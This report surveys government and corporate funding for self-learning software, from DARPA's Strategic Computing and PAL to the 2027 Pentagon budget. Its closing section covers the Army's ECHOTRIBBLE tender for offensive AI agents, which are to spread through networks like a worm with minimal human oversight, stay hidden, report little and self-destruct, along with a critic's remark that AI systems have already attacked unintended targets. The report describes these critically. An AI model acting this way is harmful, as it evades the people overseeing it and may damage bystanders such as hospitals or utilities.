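# Government and corporate research into self-learning software, and the cyberwarfare motives behind its funding

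## What self-learning software is, and who pays for it

Self-learning software improves by learning from data or by trial and error, and then acts with little or no human direction. Researchers also call it an autonomous learning system. Some of it sorts email or plays board games. Other programs run commands on computers, which makes them useful for both protecting computer networks and breaking into them. Companies now pay for most of the research, and governments pay for some, often through their armed forces. Ideas and products pass between companies and governments.

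### Learned and programmed software

Most software does only what a programmer has spelled out. A spam filter built this way follows a list of rules, such as throwing out any message that offers free pills or comes from certain addresses. A spammer who writes "fr3e pills" gets through until somebody adds a rule. A learning filter works from examples instead of written rules. It counts how often each word appears in the messages a user has marked as junk and in the messages the user has kept, then uses the counts to estimate how likely a new message is to be junk. It updates the counts whenever the user corrects it.

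The same contrast appears in network security. A scripted defender might cut a computer off from the network whenever that computer contacts a blacklisted address. It will do so every time, even when the contact is harmless and the computer runs a hospital's payroll. A learning defender practises against thousands of simulated intrusions and develops its own pattern of when to isolate a machine, when to wait and when to set out a decoy. It may cope with a sequence of events that none of its engineers foresaw, but they no longer have a readable list of reasons for its actions. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on automated network defence, describes defenders trained by trial and error as opaque and hard to move from one network to another.

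Most of today's leading systems learn by deep learning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, deep learning replaces hand-written instructions with training on examples. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units. When the output is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, and repeats this over millions or even trillions of examples. The finished model's abilities are stored in those weights, which a person opening the model's file would see only as numbers.

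### Trained for one task, or built on a general model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The software tries actions, and the training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. Andrew Barto, who shared computing's Turing Award with Richard Sutton for developing the method, explains in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) how it differs from learning by example, where every example comes with the right answer and training reduces the software's error. A reward is more like a film's score on a review website, which shows the film-maker how well the film did but not what would have made it better, so the only way to raise the score is to try something different next time. The software therefore has to divide its effort between repeating what has worked and testing what might work better.

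*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes a defender trained this way in a simulated network. A language model proposed the rewards, including a high reward for placing decoys in one version. Software of this kind does one job in one setting, and this defender faced only an attacker that followed a fixed rule of thumb and did not learn.

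Other systems start from a general language model. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text and then refines it, partly by reinforcement learning. These systems therefore use reinforcement learning too, but their training is broader. To turn the model into an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, the developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a command line. The same agent can then book a trip, repair a program or search a network for weak points, depending on the user's request.

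*COHORT* cites an early sign that this breadth matters for security. In 2023 Rigaki and colleagues set general language models to attack a simulated network. Without any practice in that setting, the models matched or beat attackers trained for that purpose. Somebody has to commission a single-task attacker or defender, but a government can buy a general model that a company has already built to sell for office work and programming.

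### Finding a flaw helps both sides

The term "dual-use" has two meanings here. Andrew Bowne, a US military lawyer, applies it to technology that suits both civilian and military purposes, and calls AI the quintessential case in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). In cybersecurity, the term also covers tools that serve both defence and attack.

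Suppose a web server fails to check the length of the text that a visitor sends. The excess can spill into a part of the computer's memory where it does not belong, and a visitor who chooses the text carefully may be able to run commands on the machine. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an intruder could use. The carefully chosen text is an exploit, the code or method that uses the flaw. The repair, or patch, is a line of code that adds the check. The software's maker, a thief and an intelligence agency all do the same work until they find the vulnerability.

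*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to find its weak points. The results can help an intruder get in as well as help the owner fix those weak points. Companies also have commercial reasons to develop this skill, without any military motive. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that AI companies invest heavily in models that read and write code because customers pay for that, and that a model that understands code well is also better at finding and exploiting its flaws.

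A recent case involved PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers working with AI turned a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits in two weeks. *PHP2Shell*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), adds that AI helped defenders test the fixes, and that website operators around the world took services offline on October 21, 2026 as a precaution.

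Even a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, received an emergency patch on July 17, 2026, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

Whether attackers or defenders gain more is an open question. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* sets out the usual arguments. Defenders have to find and patch every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one. But most attacks take several steps, and each gives the defender a chance to detect the attack.

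Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, put the question to a direct test by giving the same AI systems the same flaws, once to exploit and once to repair. In five pieces of software with flaws whose solutions were not public, repair scored higher in two and attack in three. The team also used 209 flaws that were already public:

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
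|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The last of these gaps is small enough to be due to chance. In 92 of 524 tests run after the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded. The researchers chose software they knew well, and attacks and repairs had different criteria for success, so these results do not show how offence and defence compare in general. They are still evidence against any simple claim that AI favours one side.

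The distinction between offensive and defensive cyber operations is clearer in military terminology than in the technology. Offensive operations break into or disrupt other people's computer systems, and defensive ones protect one's own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the official definitions of the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. Under these definitions, offensive operations "project power by the application of force in and through cyberspace", while defensive operations protect the department's own or friendly systems. But the policy of "defending forward" extends defence beyond the department's own networks. US forces disrupt hostile activity at its source, which may mean disrupting an adversary's network on suspicion. Money budgeted for defensive operations may therefore fund software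 that operates inside other people's computers.

### What a government gets for its money

Governments pay for self-learning software in several ways. US law separates the two oldest by their main purpose. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a contract when it mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's own use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support some public purpose and does not expect to take much part in the work. (If it does expect to, the instrument is a cooperative agreement.)

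A research grant pays for new knowledge. In 1977 the US Air Force's research office began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which Andrew Barto joined that year and Richard Sutton soon afterwards. The project's task was to assess a theory by A.H. Klopf, an Air Force scientist, who held that living things try to maximise something like pleasure, whereas most physiologists believed they mainly seek balance. Parts of the theory failed, but the part about maximising grew into modern reinforcement learning. The Air Force received annual reports and a final report, but no device or program, and the researchers published their findings for anyone to use.

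Barto describes this work as driven purely by curiosity. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a critical study of the Pentagon's grant solicitations (the public documents in which an agency describes the work it wants and invites bids), is more suspicious of the word "basic". It argues that basic and applied research are not separate worlds, and that an agency can steer either towards future wars. The two accounts could both be true. Barto, as a recipient of the funding, can vouch for the researchers' motives, but the Air Force may have had its own reasons for wanting one of its scientists' theories assessed, and the researchers' freedom is little evidence of what those reasons were.

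In a prize competition, an agency announces a problem, anyone eligible may attempt it, and the agency pays only the winners, after they have produced a result. The losers cover their own costs. The US General Services Administration's *Prize competitions* explains that prizes leave entrants free to choose their own approach and can attract people from outside the field.

An agency uses a development contract to buy a tool. It picks a supplier, usually describes the work in detail, and pays as the work proceeds. This suits a ship better than a learning system, whose makers often discover what it can do only by training and testing it. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they preferred contracts they could negotiate quickly and revise during the work. Bowne recommends that the Pentagon use "other transactions" more often. These are agreements exempt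 from many of the ordinary purchasing rules.

An agency that buys a commercial service gets access to a finished product at once and pays only a fraction of what it cost to develop. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models, reached 1.7 million active users within about six months, and users had built 100,000 custom agents on it, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. (The writer had worked on the project at Google, one of the suppliers.) But the company selling the service normally keeps the model and sets a usage policy, which governs what customers may do with it.

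### Spin-off and spin-on

Economists call it spin-off when military research passes into civilian products. *Guns and butter*, a study of knowledge flows between the defence and civilian sectors, gives the standard example, the internet. Spin-on is the reverse, the passage of civilian technology into military use, and *U.S. Military Innovation In The 21st Century* presents AI as a leading case.

The Air Force helped to pay for the early development of reinforcement learning, which UMass Amherst now calls a foundation of applications "from chatbots like ChatGPT to medicine to robots". Companies later sold the armed forces access to such chatbots. But the Air Force was only one contributor to the field. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over much of the funding, the basic idea came from psychologists who studied animals, and a checkers program had used a form of it decades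 earlier. Barto's citation record shows that the work spread slowly at first. The Air Force grant mattered, but nobody can say how much longer the field would have taken to develop without it.

### Three questions, and why secrecy makes them hard

Why do governments fund self-learning software, and how much of their motive is cyberwarfare? Does state research still shape what companies build, or do states now follow companies' lead? Does competition among states and among companies weaken or strengthen safety practice?

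Bowne argues that AI, unlike earlier military technologies, advances mainly through commercial funding and for civilian uses. That describes who pays today, but not how much companies rely on older public research or adjust their products to attract military customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can press companies to put speed ahead of managing risks. Competition could also have the opposite effect, since an army that expects to rely on a system in combat has good reason to insist that it works.

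Much of the evidence that might settle these questions is secret. The Congressional Research Service lists a classified presidential directive on cyber operations from 2012, the classified memorandum that replaced it in 2018, and a classified Pentagon cyber strategy from 2022. The public has only a summary of the 2022 strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders also know little about how developers build and test most advanced models, and least about the systems that companies use only in-house.

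Public evidence is therefore incomplete. A solicitation shows only what an agency is willing to say openly that it wants, often years before anyone uses the results. A simulation can show that software is able to do something, but not that anyone has done it in a real operation. News of a real operation usually comes from the victim, or from a government or company that has its own reasons for releasing some facts and withholding others. Spending figures can leave out classified programmes, and even complete figures would not show whether the official who approved a grant for general learning research was thinking of factory robots or foreign power grids.

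## What research agencies said they wanted, 1983 to 2025

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies for research that might give the US armed forces an advantage. For more than forty years, it has publicly explained why it funds AI. Mostly it wanted machines that could handle situations nobody had programmed them for, and commanders who could decide faster. Cyber operations became an explicit purpose only in the 2010s, and even then they were usually one use among several. DARPA also wrote these explanations to persuade Congress to fund the work, so each promise needs comparing with what researchers then built.

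### Strategic Computing

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". DARPA wanted computers that could adapt in the field, and the plan gives an example from a then-recent conflict. Four aircraft came over the horizon in a group and then split in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was simple, but programmers had to write and test it at home and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days.

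The plan gave other reasons too: the United States relied on smarter weapons to hold off larger armies, and new computers would create civilian markets. Neither its summary nor its chapter on military needs mentions breaking into computer networks or defending them.

Learning was a small part of DARPA's plan, which treated systems that learn from experience as a future extension. Most of the intelligence would come from expert systems, programs in which engineers write down a specialist's reasoning as rules.

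The plan promised three demonstrations: a vehicle that could scout a battlefield by itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and software to help naval commanders plan. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, these were largely a way to sell the programme. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to advance computing broadly and thought it foolish to promise particular products, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would not pay for anything so vague. The Army, the vehicle's intended customer, saw no pressing need for it and committed no money to its early development, so the vehicle's prominence in the plan is poor evidence that anybody in the Army wanted it.

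The naval software was the clear success. By 1987 a system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters could cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes. The pilot's assistant passed a test in a simulated cockpit in 1988, but it needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, and it never entered service. The scout vehicle did worst. Work on it continued at Carnegie Mellon University, whose later vehicles were far better than anything that existed in 1983 but still could not do what the plan had promised.

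*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts the programme's final cost at $1 billion. DARPA commissioned the history and then withdrew funding for it, and Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records. They conclude that the programme failed to produce machine intelligence but did produce useful parts, including speech recognition and computers that split a problem among many processors. The programme's logistics software reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to cover all its spending on AI.

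DARPA wound the programme down partly because engineers had to build each expert system separately, and a general version never worked. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 also hurt the programme, and successive managers had different plans. DARPA gradually turned to faster computers for scientific problems, and the programme ended quietly in June 1993.

### From command posts to Siri

DARPA returned to learning software in 2003 with the Personalized Assistant that Learns, or PAL. DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)* says the aim was to make military decisions faster and with fewer staff, which would make command posts smaller, more mobile and less vulnerable. DARPA wrote this after the programme ended, so it is weaker evidence of what officials wanted in 2003 than the original solicitation would be.

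PAL cost $150 million over five years and involved more than 300 researchers at 22 institutions, according to *Artificial intelligence* by SRI International, a Californian research institute. SRI led the part called CALO. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* describes CALO as an office assistant that would learn from its user while organising information, tracking tasks and scheduling meetings. The Army used elements of PAL in its Command Post of the Future, which combines several streams of data in one display.

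The best-known result was Siri, a civilian product. SRI's *Siri* recounts that the institute set up a company in 2007 to sell the technology to consumers. Apple bought the company in April 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone 4S in October 2011. This is a clear case of spin-off, but the military was not the only funder. Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) describes a separate SRI effort on mobile services, with some research sponsored by the phone industry. The idea for Siri came from combining that work with CALO's office assistant. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let SRI license the results of government-funded research.

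None of these accounts mentions a cyber purpose. DARPA wanted to help officers handle information, and much of what it bought was also useful for everyday tasks such as scheduling.

### Learning without forgetting

DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced a four-year programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, to address a problem much like the radar's. Most learning systems stop learning once they go into use, so engineers have to take them out of service and retrain them to handle a new kind of situation. DARPA wanted systems that would keep learning as they worked, within limits they could not override. Its main example was a driverless car that becomes safer with experience.

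Adjusting a neural network's weights for a new task can worsen its performance on an old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, in which the system reconstructs examples of old tasks from memory and trains on them alongside the new one. Pilly (2019), of the programme contractor HRL Laboratories, reported a test in which learning further tasks raised a network's error on the first task by 134% without replay and by under 2% with it.

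More realistic settings were harder. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the programme's five main systems, all in simulators. The systems searched houses for objects, recognised things from a drone, drove vehicles, explored an open world and played the strategy game StarCraft 2. One measure compared how well a system did on old tasks before and after it learned new ones, with a negative score for forgetting. The house-searching robot scored −60 at first, −14 after its developers changed the method, and +4 after further work, but the last result varied too much between runs to show that forgetting had stopped.

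The driving system's developers suspected that it was protecting old learning too strongly, including tasks it had only partly learned, so they cut the protection to a tenth of its usual strength. Its performance relative to specialist systems rose by about 30%, but it learned only about half as efficiently.

According to *L2M*, DARPA's official page for the programme, the military reason for all this is that situations in war are unpredictable and forces must react quickly. That would apply to a network under attack as much as to a vehicle. But the launch statement mentions cybersecurity only as a field in which the Pentagon was already using AI, and none of the five systems attacked or defended a network. Baker and colleagues explain that the settings were varied mainly to study lifelong learning in many contexts. According to Osborn's *The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency is pursuing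 an unprecedented machine-learning “breakthrough”*, Hava Siegelmann, who ran the programme, described a different project, GARD, as the one oriented towards cybersecurity. GARD aimed to protect learning systems from inputs designed to fool them.

### When cyber operations became a stated purpose

DARPA used the word "cyberwarfare" in 2012, when it invited bids for Plan X, a system to help military staff map networks and plan operations in them. Budget justifications, in which an agency explains each part of its request to Congress, are often better evidence than announcements because they give a sum for each purpose. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists a Cyber Technology project that received $41 million in fiscal year 2016. The project aimed to secure military systems, make cyber operations more effective and enable "new cyber-warfighting capabilities". DARPA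 requested no more money under that heading.

In the same document DARPA lists five uses for its AI project: intelligence analysis, command and control, cyberspace operations, electronic warfare and robotics. The project's actual work in those years included translating rare languages, extracting facts from text and getting AI systems to explain their conclusions. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) continues the figures. In millions of dollars, they run as follows:

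| Fiscal year | Network security project | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 210 | 47 |
| 2017 | 255 | 56 |
| 2018 | 262 | 69 |
| 2019 | 256 | 97 |
| 2020 (request) | 259 | 161 |

Within one applied research programme, DARPA at first spent far more on its network security project than on its AI project, but almost all the later growth was in AI. The two projects do not cover everything DARPA spent on either subject, but their figures do not suggest that cyber operations were driving the increase. DARPA's explanation was that military operations in "emerging domains" had become too fast for people to handle without help. Those domains may well include cyberspace, but the project's summary does not name them.

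The heading "network security" also covers work that is not purely defensive. DARPA's HACCS programme was meant to fight botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. Its software would find the hijacked computers, which belong to the botnet's victims, identify their known vulnerabilities and generate exploits to break in. Autonomous agents would then move through the network and disable the malicious software. DARPA planned to test the agents in artificial environments in 2019 and 2020, and wrote that US agencies with the legal authority could eventually use them across the internet. Other projects, such as CASTLE and a British programme, instead train software to defend simulated networks.

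DARPA announced its AI Next campaign in September 2018, promising more than $2 billion over several years. The main aims were AI that could use context and common sense, explain itself, resist deception and learn from less data. The many applications DARPA mentioned included analysing cyberattacks, spotting fake images and controlling artificial limbs. Because the campaign was partly a new label for existing programmes, it did not deliver a single system that could be compared with the promise.

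The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up as an advisory body, made the cyber argument more forcefully in its final report of March 2021. It warned that people would be unable to keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks unless they had AI of their own. It also recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year, to $32 billion in 2026. Its recommendations were not binding, and cyberattacks were only one of its concerns, along with disinformation, drones and competition with China. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, companies that stood to gain from such spending.

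By 2023 DARPA was explicit about the cyber purpose. Its open call for proposals, *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), invited ideas in four areas, including "Advantage in cyber operations", where the office wanted to use AI to produce cyber tools that "operate beyond the capacity or speed of humans". Making software more secure was a separate area, which suggests that "advantage" meant more than defence, although DARPA did not say so. The call does not show whether any such tools were built.

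### Sales pitches and secrets

Documents like these may not fully reveal an agency's motives. Roland and Shiman observe that agencies often justify ambitious research with hyperbole and optimism, because that is how they win budgets. An official who wants to fund general research has good reason to connect it to whatever Congress fears at the time. In 1983, Congress feared massed enemy forces and Japan's computer industry. More recently its fears have included cyberattacks, so officials may have used some of the cyber language to sell research they wanted anyway.

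Because of secrecy, public documents can also understate what agencies wanted. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), told the magazine Wired about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said it would scan internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack and be able to strike back with no human involved. Snowden objected that attackers often work through computers in other countries, so the system might hit an innocent party such as a hospital. He also objected that finding the attacks would mean monitoring almost all private communications entering the United States. His account comes from an interview and does not establish that the NSA ever finished the system, or that the system would have learned from experience instead of following fixed rules. But if Snowden was right, DARPA's public documents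 would not mention one of the government's most aggressive plans for automated cyber operations.

Research agencies' public motives did not always conceal hidden ones. In the 1980s critics suspected that Strategic Computing secretly served President Reagan's missile defence programme. The suspicion was reasonable, since DARPA itself had cited missile defence as an extreme example of the need for automation. But Roland and Shiman, who saw many internal records and interviewed the people involved, found no evidence for it. Cooper had in fact helped to get missile defence moved out of DARPA.

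In his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat argued that money for defence and cyberwar would drive the development of human-level general AI. Siri and DARPA's long record of funding AI lent his argument some support. But the most general systems so far grew out of large language models, and companies and their investors paid for most of that work. Google researchers published the basic design, the transformer, in 2017. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about ten times what DARPA's applied AI project received that year.

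Barrat was therefore wrong about the main source of the money, at least for this route to general AI. Secret spending is unlikely to change that conclusion, because the companies' known funds are enough to explain what they built. The prediction was more accurate about demand, since the armed forces came to want these models, though mostly after companies had developed them for other customers.

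## What current budgets and tenders pay for

The US armed forces now want to buy AI on a far larger scale than DARPA's research projects. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027. Cyber operations make up about 1.4% of the request, much less than drones and computing hardware. But the Pentagon also pays for some cyber work under other headings, and the Army recently issued a tender for AI agents that can attack networks with little human supervision.

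### The request for 2027

The Department of War announced a total of $1.5 trillion, 42% more than current funding. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) uses a slightly lower figure, $1,450 billion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports the sums for the three categories that matter most here:

| Category | Request ($ billion) | Share of $1,450 billion |
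|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 20.5 | 1.4% |
| AI with joint command and control | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54 | 3.7% |

With the headline $1.5 trillion as the total, the last two shares fall to 3.9% and 3.6%.

Joint command and control covers the systems the military services use to share information and direct their forces. It includes the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, and the Joint Fires Network, which helps units share targeting information. The biggest item in the category is $46 billion for what MeriTalk calls a "sovereign AI arsenal".

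The categories may overlap, so adding them up could count some money twice. A drone's navigation software could belong under either AI or autonomy. Spending on counter-drone weapons definitely overlaps with autonomy. MeriTalk gives $20.6 billion for these weapons, but $14.4 billion of that also belongs to Drone Dominance, the programme that makes up nearly all of the autonomy category.

Going by these labels, cyber is a much weaker motive than drones, targeting and command. The Pentagon wants more than two and a half times as much for autonomous systems as for cyber. Officials cited recent wars to explain the drone money. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the budget, pointed to drone-on-drone fighting in Ukraine, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*.

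### How much depends on a second bill

Congress normally funds the Pentagon through an annual appropriations bill. For 2027 the Pentagon wants $350 billion, about 24% of its total request, through a separate reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster.

According to the Department of War, all of the $46 billion for sovereign AI and all of the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance would come from that second bill. These sums make up about four-fifths of the AI and command category and almost all of the autonomy category. The reconciliation request has no heading for cyber, so most of the $20.5 billion for cyber presumably belongs to the annual bill. Cyber is the smallest of the three categories and probably the least dependent on reconciliation.

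The annual defense spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft on November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the committee had yet to amend it and vote on it. The Pentagon's budget request is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon wants than of what it will be able to spend.

### Computers and drones

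Some reports put the sovereign AI request at $4.2 billion instead of $46 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* took the smaller number from the Pentagon's list of planned purchases, where it is the only line with "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence" in its name. The budget overview also lists $29.5 billion for the same programme under "Major Equipment, OSD" (Office of the Secretary of Defense) and $12.3 billion in running costs for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which operates many of the Pentagon's networks. The three amounts add up to $46 billion.

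The money would mostly buy computing power. The Pentagon complains that its units have been buying clusters of AI chips separately, and it wants shared systems that the government owns. The plan includes a central site for training models, regional computing centres at home and abroad, and smaller computers in containers for use in the field. Contractors would still own some of the facilities. Defence Blog connects the request to competition with China, whose army is also buying AI. But the military could use the same chips to translate documents, choose targets or look for flaws in software, and the overview does not break down the spending by use.

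There are also two totals for autonomy funding. The larger, $54.6 billion, is the full research and development request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office in charge of the Drone Dominance money. The smaller, $53.6 billion, is just the reconciliation money for Drone Dominance. The $1 billion difference is probably part of the annual bill. DefenseScoop reports that the group received $225.9 million in 2026, so its budget would grow about 240-fold.

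Although this is officially research money, little of it would go to research on learning software. The overview divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems and assuring manufacturers of demand | 16.9 |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces in the field | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let machines work together | 4.5 |
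| Staff, training and exercises | 4.3 |

Only the $4.5 billion, about 8% of the total, is mainly for software, though the drones will also contain some. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, told reporters that the drone and counter-drone money was all going into "existing systems and technologies". Whitney defended using the research account, saying that drones change within weeks, so the Pentagon does not want to commit to buying one model for years. The Army plans to cut its spending on science and technology, which pays for early-stage research, from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, according to MeriTalk.

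On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a commander is to be chosen by January 7, 2027 and initial operations are to start by October 1. Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission statement concerns building and supplying "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and does not mention cyber operations. The Pentagon currently uses "autonomous" usually to mean drones and other vehicles, so a search for that word would find little of the software that works inside networks.

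### Cyber money under other names

The $20.5 billion for cyber is a poor measure of what the Pentagon spends on learning software for cyber operations. MeriTalk says the money is for protection against persistent intruders and a move to "zero trust" security, in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside. Much of that is ordinary security work that needs no AI, so in one way the figure is too high. The Pentagon's announcement also mentions "robust cyber operations" but does not give a separate sum for them.

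In another way the figure is too low, because other parts of the budget can also fund AI for cyber operations. A $500 million line for AI projects includes automating intelligence reports, manufacturing, maintenance and work "in support of cyber operations". A further $2.4 billion is for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The overview says only that this will speed up "disruptive capabilities", which might mean cyber weapons, and that the details are classified. The $46 billion of computing power could also serve cyber operations. And the government publishes only totals for its intelligence budgets, which pay for much of the NSA's work.

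Cyber Command, which directs the US military's cyber operations, got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is using the money to test commercial AI and to build systems that let its staff switch between different companies' models. Its first AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into both attack and defence. The cyber motive is therefore real and openly stated, but public budgets do not show how much is spent on it. The total could be several times the sums labelled as cyber AI and still be small beside the drone programme.

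### Companies spend far more

At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Together that is about $500 billion, most of it for data centres and their equipment, although Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. The Pentagon's $46 billion is about 9% as much, and MeriTalk describes it as paying for several years' work. The three budget categories combined come to $133 billion if none of them overlap, about a quarter of the companies' planned total.

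Even if Congress approved the Pentagon's full request, the Pentagon would not be the main force behind the growth of AI computing. But its request for sovereign AI is larger than Meta's entire capital spending in 2024, which was about $39 billion. A company might well adapt a product built for other customers to win part of that money.

Published European funding for AI in cybersecurity is much smaller. Britain set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8.22 million in government funding. In 2025 it promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons, so more of its published spending also goes to targeting than to cyber research. In June 2025 the European Commission offered about €90.5 million, but this had to cover other security tools and encryption that can withstand quantum computers as well as generative AI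 for cybersecurity.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

A tender can reveal more than a budget about what an army wants its software to do. Army Cyber Command, which runs the US Army's defensive and offensive cyber operations, is seeking a platform of AI agents under the code name ECHOTRIBBLE. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) follows the process through public records. In June 2026 the command's technology centre and a partner organisation, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, held an event for possible suppliers. The 43 attendees included staff from Amazon Web Services, a university and an Air Force cyber squadron. Companies later sent in 65 proposals. Five companies presented their ideas to an assessment team, which chose one on October 8. The organisers did not name the winner.

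In the June slides, a prototype was due around November 23, six months after the planned start of work. But in October the organisers had still not issued a contract, so a prototype that takes six months would not be ready before April 2027.

The public documents describe a tool that moves through computer systems by itself, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". It "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In one example in the slides, the software starts on a single laptop, searches the local network and creates adapted versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

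ECHOTRIBBLE is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to a set of answers to suppliers' questions obtained by The Intercept and reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). This resolves much of the doubt left by the description, which could also fit a defensive tool. An army might want software that hunts down intruders on its own computers, and "threats/targets" could refer to either side's machines. Neutralising, in the same answers, could mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target".

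That definition is still vague. "Deleting the threat from the target" sounds like removing an enemy's program without damaging the computer, as DARPA's HACCS agents were meant to do with botnets. "Disabling the threat completely" could mean making the whole machine unusable. The difference would matter a great deal if an enemy had broken into a computer belonging to a hospital or a power company.

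Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises more of The Intercept's findings. The software would behave much like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It would stay hidden, send little information back to the Army and destroy itself when finished. The Army could set "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where, but the software would also need to be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior".

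These requirements describe what the software should do more than how to build it. A conventional program could carry several ready-made versions of itself and install the one that suited each device. Learning software would be more useful on a network its makers had not foreseen. But the most capable commercial models run in data centres, which an agent on an air-gapped network could not contact. It would have to carry a smaller model or depend more on instructions written in advance. The winning design may therefore resemble a commercial AI agent less than the word "agent" suggests.

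Critics worry mainly that the software will damage the wrong systems. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who founded a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, told The Intercept that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems have already attacked computers that were not their intended targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, was more concerned that an adversary might direct its operations from a US water utility's computers, and that an agent going through them could shut down the utility too. Snowden had made a similar objection to MonsterMind. William Marcellino of RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, argued that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that a soldier uses to recognise when an action is a bad idea.

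Software can cause this kind of damage without learning anything. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, followed fixed rules and still spread to companies around the world. An agent with good judgement might even do less harm than a worm that infects everything it can reach. But the makers of a conventional worm can read its rules and work out where it might go. An agent that chooses its own route is harder to predict, and the Army wants this one to report back as little as possible.

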